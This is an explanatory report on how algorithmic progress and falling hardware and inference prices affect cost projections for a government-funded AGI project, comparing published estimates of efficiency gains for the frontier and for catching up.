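# Algorithmic progress and the timing of spending in national AGI cost projections

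## Where does algorithmic progress enter an AGI budget?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at the level of skilled people. In recent years forecasters, researchers and an advisory body to the US Congress have discussed whether a government might pay to build it, much as the United States paid for the atomic bomb and the Moon landings. Anyone estimating the cost of such a programme has to estimate how much computation training the system would take. That amount keeps falling as researchers find methods that reach the same result with less computation. This improvement, usually called algorithmic progress, is fast enough that the same system could cost many times less if a government paid for it a few years later.

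### What counts as a national AGI project

A national AGI project is a government-led or government-funded programme to build AI at or beyond the frontier, meaning the most capable models at the time. People use the phrase loosely, but Berg and Ho (2025) proposed a definition in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI. In their definition, the US government starts the project, private companies' AI resources (above all their chips) are pooled, and total investment in compute (computing power) reaches a share of gross domestic product (GDP) similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak.

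The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of GDP at its peak, and the same share of US GDP in 2025 would be about $122 billion. NASA's budget was about 0.8 per cent of GDP at the height of Apollo, equivalent to $244 billion in 2025. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone, without extra money, would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year.

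The idea gained some official standing in November 2024 through the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of trade with China, asked it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It recommended multiyear contracting authority, so that officials could commit money to AI, cloud and data-centre companies for years ahead. It also recommended a "DX" rating, the top priority in US defence procurement, which moves an order ahead of a supplier's other business. The Commission did not specify a sum. It defines AGI as systems that match people in every cognitive domain and beat the sharpest human minds at every task, which is more demanding than the usual definition. A harder target presumably needs more compute, so two governments that both announce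 an "AGI project" could be paying for quite different systems.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had already forecast something bigger in *The Project*, a 2024 essay in Situational Awareness. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, that the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and that Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. By comparison, US federal agencies committed a little over $5 billion in July 2026 to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). That is about a fiftieth of one year of Apollo-scale spending. The money goes to 278 projects that use AI to speed up scientific research, so the Genesis Mission is not a national AGI project in Berg and Ho's sense.

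### The cost formula

Engineers measure the compute used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on two numbers. How much a dollar achieves depends on price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, and it rises as chips improve. Algorithmic efficiency rises as developers need less compute to reach a given capability. If it improves 3× a year, the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year.

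The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, as Epoch AI points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, because much of the gain probably comes from better training data. Measured rates range from around 3× a year to much higher than the 6× found in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities.

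Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the path from money to results in two steps. Price-performance converts dollars into a compute budget in FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency then converts the compute budget into a model's performance. A budget office has to work the other way round, from a target back to a sum of money, and that gives the basic formula:

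cost in year t = F ÷ (P × aᵗ × hᵗ)

Here F is the number of FLOP the target would need with year-0 methods, P is the number of FLOP a dollar buys in year 0, a is the yearly algorithmic gain, and h is the yearly hardware gain.

Suppose that the target needs 10²⁹ FLOP with the methods of year 0. Suppose also that a dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is roughly what Berg and Ho's figures imply for a 100-day run on Nvidia's H100 chip. In year 0 the run costs 10²⁹ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10¹² dollars, or a trillion. With a = 3 and h = 1.3, the cost in year 3 is

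10²⁹ ÷ (10¹⁷ × 3³ × 1.3³) ≈ $17 billion.

A trillion dollars is about four years of spending at the Apollo share of GDP, and $17 billion is less than a month's. Without the algorithmic term, the year-3 cost would be about $455 billion instead of $17 billion. Berg and Ho's own calculation includes a hardware gain of 1.3× a year but no algorithmic gain, because they were estimating how much physical compute the money would buy.

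F is the least certain number in the formula, and the 10²⁹ used above is only illustrative. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, which researchers can measure directly (for example as its error in predicting text), from its capabilities, meaning the problems it can solve in the world. Performance rises smoothly with compute, while capabilities can appear abruptly and are harder to predict. Because AGI is a capability, someone has to guess what level of performance would amount to it before anyone can say how many FLOP it takes.

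The price P also depends on an accounting choice. The 10¹⁷ figure comes from charging the whole purchase price of the chips to a single 100-day run, although the chips can still be used afterwards. If the project spread that price over four years of continuous use, the run's hardware bill would be about a fifteenth as large. But the project must also pay for salaries and for the experiments and trial runs that engineers need before attempting a run of unprecedented size.

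Many projections also use effective compute, which is easy to misuse in a budget. It is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, using methods nine times as efficient as those of the base year, the run's effective compute is 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) estimates that effective compute grows about 10× a year. It multiplies 1.5× from better hardware, 2.5× from rising investment and 3× from better algorithms to get 11.25×, then rounds down.

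The 2.5× does not belong in the cost formula because it measures the yearly growth in developers' spending. Only the hardware and algorithmic factors lower the price of a given result, and together they come to 4.5× a year on these figures. A planner who took the 10× as the yearly fall in cost would underestimate the cost by a factor of about eleven after three years.

### Reaching a fixed level and keeping up with the frontier

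The letter a in the formula can stand for two different rates. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, distinguishes them by what a researcher would have to observe. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already reached. It is fairly easy to measure from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Frontier progress is the gain that better algorithms bring in the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute. Measuring it requires estimating what the old methods would have achieved at a scale that nobody tried at the time.

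Scher gives reasons why catch-up and frontier progress may run at different speeds. Once a strong model exists, developers can train smaller ones on its outputs (distillation), which speeds up only catch-up progress. Other developers also learn from the first success that a capability is possible, and sometimes how to achieve it. On the other hand, if extra compute brings little improvement at the frontier, better algorithms may be worth a great deal there.

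A project that aims to build AGI first has to budget using the frontier rate of algorithmic progress, because there is no existing AGI system to distil. The catch-up rate applies only after someone else has built one. Scher's lower estimate of catch-up progress is 16× a year, which would divide the FLOP requirement by about 4,000 over three years, compared with 27 at 3× a year. Using the higher rate to budget for a project that intends to be first would make it look far cheaper than it would be.

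There are also two different costs. The fixed-capability cost is the cost, at a given date, of reaching one unchanging level of capability. The formula above gives this cost, which falls every year as long as a and h are greater than 1. The cost of parity is the cost of matching the frontier as it stands at a given date.

Suppose the leading developer spends S dollars on a training run in year t. A national project that buys the same chips at the same price and knows the same methods needs the same number of FLOP to match the leader's model, so the cost of parity is also S. Better algorithms and cheaper chips help both parties equally, so a and h cancel out.

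Suppose the leader spends $10 billion on a model in year 0. With a = 3 and h = 1.3, a project could reproduce that model in year 3 for about $170 million. If the leader has multiplied its spending by 2.5 each year, matching its year-3 model would cost about $156 billion. Both figures assume the same three years of algorithmic progress.

The cancellation is exact only when the project and the leader use the same methods. Pilz and colleagues observe that leading developers have become reluctant to publish their methods. A project without those methods would have to pay more than S, though one that can train on the leader's outputs might pay less.

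Language models have already gone through a small version of this. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing, according to figures collected by Pilz and colleagues. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could reach the same performance for a tenth of the price. Pilz and colleagues call this fall in the cost of a given level of performance the access effect. The same efficiency gain also lets a developer get a better model for the same budget, which they call the performance effect. Meanwhile, the cost of a frontier model rose. By 2023 OpenAI had reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4, about twenty times the figure for GPT-3.

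Better algorithms may even raise the cost of parity. Epoch AI argues this in *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, citing the past decade, when compute spending rose by more than three orders of magnitude while algorithms improved quickly. Its explanation is that efficiency gains raise what a developer can expect from a very large run, making it a better investment. This holds only as long as more capability is worth more money. Spending on computers rose to about 1 per cent of US GDP by 2000, then fell as the market became saturated, and Epoch AI accepts that AI spending could follow the same pattern if AI's usefulness reaches a ceiling.

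A government that wants a particular capability, and does not mind who else has it, can pay several times less for each year it waits. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if costs fall 4× a year, an AI workload that needs $1 billion of computing now would need about $250,000 in six years. But rivals who keep spending will advance the frontier in the meantime, so the government that waited will get a capability its rivals have already surpassed. Where the value lies in matching or leading rivals, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge it may in cyber-defence, the relevant cost is that of keeping up with them, and waiting does not reduce it.

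## How fast are training algorithms improving?

The cost formula depends on a, the yearly gain from better algorithms. Most central estimates fall between 3× and 10× a year, but the uncertainty around each is so large that a planner could defend almost any figure from 2× to 50×.

Researchers usually infer algorithmic progress by comparing models from different years. They estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute and credit the rest to better algorithms and data. Their methods differ mainly in how they measure performance and estimate what extra compute alone would have achieved.

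### Text prediction

The most widely quoted figure, 3× a year, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They studied models from 2012 to 2023 and measured performance by perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts each next word in unseen text. They gathered over 400 models with scores on standard text collections, including 231 for which they also knew the publication date, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the amount of training text.

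They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the error (the logarithm of perplexity), N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. To account for better algorithms, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow by a constant percentage each year. For example, a 2020 model trained on a billion words might count as if it had trained on several billion words with 2015 methods. They estimated the growth rates by fitting the formula to the models' scores. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

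By this method, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an improvement of about 2.7× a year (2^(12/8.4)), usually rounded to 3×, and the ends of the interval correspond to 6.3× and 1.8× a year. Ho and colleagues also compared about 90 versions of the formula. The ten that best predicted the performance of models left out of the fit gave a similar median, 7.8 months, but a wider interval, 1.5 to 17.6 months.

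Developers adopted better algorithms and larger training runs over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. The formula also treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at MIT, has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho conceded in a 2026 review for Epoch AI that this objection could be devastating. Ho also reported a much wider interval for the 2024 estimate, 1.5× to 64× a year, after a recalculation with updated data.

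The 3× estimate also covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers use reinforcement learning and other methods to teach the model to solve problems and follow instructions. The data end in 2023, and leading developers have put far more effort into post-training since then.

### Benchmarks on one scale

A government would be paying for what a model can do, which researchers usually test with benchmarks, or standard sets of questions or tasks. No single benchmark covers enough years to show a trend, because early models score zero on the hard ones and recent models get nearly everything right on the easy ones. The Rosetta Stone paper of December 2025, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore combines 38 benchmarks into one scale.

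They gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, and assumed that the model's score follows

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The researchers fitted all the capabilities and difficulties at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models. Models that took both an easy and a hard benchmark tie the two together, so the scale can compare models that never took the same one. On this scale GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 2.65. The best available model improved by about 0.55 units a year.

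The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × log F + b

Here log is the natural logarithm and k is the capability a model gains each time developers multiply its compute by e (about 2.72). The term b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data, and a model with a higher b needs less compute to reach the same capability. To find k, the researchers needed models that differ in compute but not in method, so they used three families from Meta (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1) with four models in each. The average k was 0.168.

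With k in hand, they could calculate b for every model as C − k × log F. Among models at the frontier, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. Suppose a developer wants the same capability a year later. Since b is now 0.297 higher, k × log F can be 0.297 lower, so log F can fall by

0.297 ÷ 0.168 = 1.77

and the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6.

The answer is very sensitive to k, because the calculation divides by k and then exponentiates. If k were 0.12 and b still rose by 0.297 a year, the gain would be e^2.475, or 12×. If k were 0.20, it would be 4.4×. The real sensitivity is greater still, because k also affects b. A low k means that extra compute explains little of the improvement, which leaves more for algorithms to explain. The published results by source of k show both effects:

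| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× (1.1× to 6.5×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| Average of the three LLaMA families | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) |

The estimate that uses all models is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so fitting a line through all of them attributes some of the algorithmic gains to compute. The researchers were also suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Without it, the central rate would be about 4× or 5×.

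They also tried a method without k. They looked for models that roughly matched an earlier model's capability with less compute, and measured how quickly the compute requirement fell. The results ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median around 10×. With so few models, a single pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million×. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* takes a similar approach to models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates 16× to 60× a year, but for catch-up progress.

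For a project that intends to be first, the 6× figure is more relevant than those larger numbers, because it comes from frontier models and excludes distilled ones. It assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which the researchers did not have enough data to test. An AGI budget depends heavily on this assumption, since the training run would probably be larger than any in the dataset.

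### The length of tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled roughly every seven months.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used this trend to estimate algorithmic progress. They assumed that the horizon depends only on effective compute. It follows that

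growth of horizon = ε × (growth of compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

where each growth rate is a log rate (a log rate of r multiplies a quantity by eʳ each year) and ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when compute rises by 1 per cent. They estimated ε at about 0.45 from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the sizes vary but the methods do not.

A doubling every seven months is a log growth rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing by 0.45 gives a rate of about 2.6 for effective compute. Physical compute had been growing nearly 4× a year, a log rate of about 1.35, and subtracting that leaves a little under 1.3 for algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 1.265 from the full data, or 3.5× a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.667 to 3.614, or about 2× to 37× a year.

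Their measure is closer to useful work than perplexity is, and it captures some of the gains from post-training. But ε, like k, is estimated from only two model families. Whitfill and colleagues also noticed that Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text. Developers who want the most from extra compute increase the text along with the model, so the Llama models make compute look less useful than it is, and algorithms more important. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this when they estimated ε, but the Rosetta Stone estimate of k has no such correction, which may be one reason the paper's rate is higher.

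### Experiments, and a pool of estimates

Researchers can also measure progress by training old and new designs under the same conditions. Hans Gundlach and colleagues did this for language models in 2025, adding and removing individual innovations in small runs of 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolating the results to about 10²³ FLOP. They accounted for an efficiency gain of 6,930× between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.2× a year. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the run, such as the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Changes that help equally at every size contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

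Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled Gundlach's result with three others. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up their own progress with a fixed stock of chips. That depends on how fast a given task becomes cheaper to run, so running costs got half the weight:

| What the estimate measures | Log rate a year | Yearly gain | Weight |
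|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on a science benchmark, after removing hardware gains | 1.17 | 3.2× | 1/2 |
| Pre-training compute for a fixed perplexity, from Ho and colleagues | 0.99 | 2.7× | 1/6 |
| Training compute for a fixed accuracy at classifying images | 0.92 | 2.5× | 1/6 |
| Gundlach's experiments, counting only gains that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1.1× | 1/6 |
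| Weighted average | 0.92 | 2.5× | |

Tadepalli notes that the estimates differ by an order of magnitude, which is true of the annual log rates, since 1.17 is thirteen times 0.09. Over five years, a log rate of 0.09 would cut the compute requirement by about a third, while 1.17 would divide it by about 350. In Tadepalli's simulations, uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty over whether AI research could accelerate itself, more than all the other inputs combined.

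For the cost of a training run, though, the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The 0.09 leaves out nearly all the gains that Gundlach measured, because it excludes any technique that works better at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of such a technique, which saves a tenth of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A government that pays for a very large run would benefit from these techniques, although it would have to ask how much of the gain came from spending on scale. Gundlach's full 2.2× a year, which includes them, is close to the other three figures in the table.

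The pooled 2.5× is a poor choice for an AGI budget for other reasons. Half of it reflects the cost of running models, and its training figures stop at 2023. It also excludes the 6× from the Rosetta Stone paper and the 3.5× from time horizons, which both draw on newer models.

### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

Estimates that use recent models are also less reliable because leading developers seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders have to guess it. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) passed on a clarification that this count includes reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied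 that because Kaplan said only "most", Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

If outsiders have overestimated the compute behind recent models, they have credited compute with gains that came from algorithms. Suppose their figures were right at the start of a two-year period but three times too high at the end. They would then have overstated the log growth rate of compute by ln(3) ÷ 2 = 0.55 a year. Correcting this in the Rosetta Stone equation raises the yearly gain in b by 0.168 × 0.55 = 0.092, from 0.297 to 0.389. The efficiency gain then rises from about 6× a year to e^(0.389 ÷ 0.168), or about 10×. The same correction would raise the 3.5× estimate from time horizons to about 6×.

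The correction applies only if outsiders' overestimate grew over time, because a constant threefold overestimate would cancel out of the growth rate. It also doesn't carry over directly to the published 6×, because Kaplan was describing models from 2026 and the Rosetta Stone data end in 2025. But extending those data to 2026 with the old compute estimates will probably give a rate that is too low. The 2024 figure of 3× does not have this problem, because Ho and colleagues used each model's published size and training data.

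Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities also marks a change from the earlier period, for which Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the gains they studied to more compute and only 5 to 40 per cent to algorithms. Some of the shift may come from how compute is counted. Epoch AI notes that the usual count covers only the final model and omits the compute used for a larger model whose outputs helped to train the final one. A national project would have to pay for that larger model too, unless it could use someone else's.

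### A best guess, and signs of acceleration

In the 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho gives a best guess of about 10× a year for algorithmic progress, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×, and admits that these numbers might change from day to day. The estimate is higher than most published central estimates partly because it is meant to include post-training, for which there is very little public data. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics benchmarks, but a single gain cannot establish a yearly rate.

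Ho also tests the figure against pairs of models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a gain of 2× to 5× a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, so 10× a year would mean a nearly million-fold gain between them. Ho finds it hard to believe that changes in design alone could produce that, and credits better training data and a few innovations that work better at larger scale.

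Ho takes some confidence from different methods all pointing to severalfold gains each year. But the Rosetta Stone and time-horizon estimates both use Epoch AI's figures for training compute and rely on Llama 3.1 for their slopes, so an error in either source would bias both estimates in the same direction. The range of 2× to 5× has the most independent support, since it fits the perplexity data, the small-scale experiments and the comparison with GPT-3. The case for 10× depends more on recent models and on post-training, where the data are thinnest.

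The rate may also have risen. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which uses the Rosetta Stone method, began growing 90 per cent faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. The Rosetta Stone researchers had found a similar jump, but their test also gave a positive result in 38 per cent of simulations with no acceleration.

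Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 for 13 of its models show a sharper change. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, calculated that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, after February 2026. OpenAI tested all the models on the same text from its own code, so a change of benchmark cannot explain the acceleration. Both more compute and better algorithms lower perplexity, so nobody can convert the new trend into a value for a without knowing how much compute was used for each model. Every estimate above uses data that end in 2025 or earlier. If algorithms account for much of the acceleration, those estimates are too low for a project that would start training in 2027 or later.

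## How quickly does an existing capability get cheaper?

Scher estimates catch-up progress at 16× to 60× a year, compared with 3× to 10× in most estimates for the frontier. Scher's estimate concerns the cost of training a model, which a developer pays once. Using a model costs money every time someone gives it a task, and a new model can be much cheaper to train than its predecessor but more expensive to run. A budget therefore needs separate rates of cost decline for training and use.

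### Training a model to match an earlier one

*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* measures capability by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks, and takes most of its training compute figures from Epoch AI's database. Scher set a threshold at every fifth point of the index and, for each one, fitted a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had needed. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for that score.

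| Index score | Record-setting models | Period | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 to Aug 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 to Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 to Jul 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 to Jul 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 to Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | Jan to Sep 2025 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | Jan to Sep 2025 | 16× |
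| 45 | 6 | Feb to Sep 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | Aug to Sep 2025 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | Aug to Sep 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | Aug to Sep 2025 | 6× |

The median of these rates is 16× a year, so the compute requirement halves every 2.9 months. Scher also averaged the slopes using weights chosen by judgement, giving no weight to thresholds above 45, which had only two models each. That average is 57× a year, usually rounded to 60×.

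Much of the gap between 16× and 57× comes from the threshold of 45, without which the weighted average would be about 25×. The first model to reach 45 was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed 45 and probably took far less compute. As Scher acknowledges, algorithms did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. Estimates for thresholds with few models are even less stable. At a score of 10, leaving out one of the three models can move the rate to anything from 1.15× to 10 million× a year.

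As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models, released about 7.5 months apart. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B did better on benchmarks with 11 times less, about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. At that pace, the training compute needed would fall by about 47× a year. But the newer model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. It produced about 60 million tokens (the word fragments models read and write) to complete the index, against 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimates that running the index cost about $38 with the newer model, 11 times the $3.40 it cost with the older one.

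### The critics, and a forecast nobody has settled

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, argued in the discussion below the post that the method is unreliable because its results vary widely and depend on choices that shouldn't matter much. Scher agreed that no particular number deserves much confidence, but replied that even the low-end results are mostly above 3×, Scher's previous estimate.

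A critic also argued that a few wasteful models explained the result. Developers are widely thought to have trained Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B with huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less. When Scher reran the analysis without these two models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. Still, planners can reasonably accept the critic's underlying point that catching up with an inefficient leader is easier than catching up with an efficient one, and that a single average describes neither case well.

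Two other objections concern the benchmarks. Developers increasingly tune models for well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. Both make later models look more capable than they are, which exaggerates the fall in compute needed for a given capability. Scher accepted these as important limitations.

How much contamination matters is hard to know, but *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) suggests that a set of benchmarks can rank models correctly and still give the wrong rate of progress. The paper estimates how fast AI prices fall at constant quality, using ten benchmarks to link older models to newer ones. Six of the ten showed signs of contamination. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of models, but under two of three statistical treatments it reduced the measured yearly fall in price by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7.

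Missing data could push Scher's estimate either way. Outsiders lack good compute figures for many closed models, including OpenAI's o1, which reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute. If it did, including it would make the line start lower and fall less steeply. But some of the missing models may be the most efficient at later dates, and including them would make the line fall more steeply.

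The most serious disagreement was about reasoning models like Qwen3, which need less training compute for a given score partly because they use more compute on every question. Scher doesn't think this matters much for the risks that motivated the post, because running costs are small next to what a malicious group could spend. One paper put the cost of a working software exploit written with AI at about $24. The critic replied that running costs do matter for tasks that models can only just do well enough to be useful. That situation is closer to the one facing a government that wants a system to do skilled work all day.

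Taking all this into account, Scher estimates a fall of about 20× a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×. Scher and Shah both made forecasts based on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025 that scored 65.9 on the index and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. Shah predicted about 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold fall, with an 80 per cent interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. Shah expected even this to overstate real catch-up progress, for the reasons above.

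The date has passed, and nobody appears to have settled either forecast. Artificial Analysis has moved to version 5 of its index. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, the company re-scored only the newest models, so a score of 65 from 2025 has no obvious equivalent on the new scale. Running small 2026 models on the 2025 benchmarks could still settle the forecasts, if the models' developers have disclosed enough to estimate the training compute.

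### The price of using a model

Buyers usually pay for AI by the token, so the simplest way to track the price of a capability is to find the lowest price per token among models that reach a given benchmark score. In 2025 Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks and found that prices had fallen 9× to 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, fell 40× a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 scored higher at $0.12 per million. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were all recent and might not last.

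Prices per token are misleading when newer models use many more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated what it cost to run a whole benchmark, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer at the time. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. For each benchmark they fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × (score, on a transformed scale) + β₂ × t

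where t is time and β₂ measures how fast the price falls for a fixed score. They used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The price fell 5× to 10× a year on GPQA Diamond and on a set of competition mathematics problems. The result for software engineering was similar but much less certain, as they had only 19 models.

They then tried to isolate the effect of better algorithms. Anyone can run an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public), so sellers can't charge much more than they spend running it. Falling prices for these models should therefore mostly reflect technical improvement rather than shrinking profit margins. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and distillation, lowered prices by about 3× a year.

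Roodman (2026) gives a higher estimate in *The plunging price of thought*, a later study for Epoch AI. It found that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13× a year, across five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise the work in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* with an example from GPQA Diamond. In January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 per cent at an average of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall.

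The price in that example fell about 80× a year, which is far from typical but illustrates that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score. Roodman and Bye estimate that the fall starts at about 75× a year and slows to 4.7× after two years. If the rate slowed steadily, the price would drop about 350-fold over the two years, compared with about 5,600-fold if the initial rate continued. Gundlach and colleagues found a related pattern across score levels, with the price of the highest GPQA Diamond scores falling 31× a year and the price of the lowest falling 1.7×.

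Part of the early drop in price may have little to do with technology. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, which competitors then erode. In a comment on their article, Nils Lehr argued that AI companies run at a loss and may be subsidising their customers, so prices could fall faster than costs. A government that runs its own model on its own chips would not benefit from either effect.

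Across the market as a whole, Zhu estimated that the price per token at constant quality fell only about 40 per cent a year, or 1.7×, between January 2025 and July 2026, and did not fall at all from January 2026. This is slower than the rates found by Epoch AI and Gundlach's group, mainly because they follow the cheapest way to reach a given score. A buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model gets something like the faster rate. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, but those data include only 14 of the 87 most cost-efficient models in an Epoch AI dataset, so they are too incomplete to rule out the 13× rate.

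Meanwhile, the best models are getting more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rises 3× to 18× a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

### Why copying is cheaper than arriving first

Distillation is probably the best-known reason an existing capability gets cheaper. Ordinary web text contains a lot of wrong or irrelevant material, while a strong model (the teacher) can write clear worked answers on exactly the subjects that the model in training (the student) needs. If the developer can also see the teacher's probabilities for each next word, the student learns which alternatives were plausible as well as which word came next. Developers can also use a strong model on a large scale to write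 training text, known as synthetic data, or to filter existing text.

The usual figures leave out the teacher model's compute, which can be large. One commenter on Scher's post pointed to a prediction that OpenAI could make GPT-5 only by building on GPT-4.5, which had taken an estimated 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

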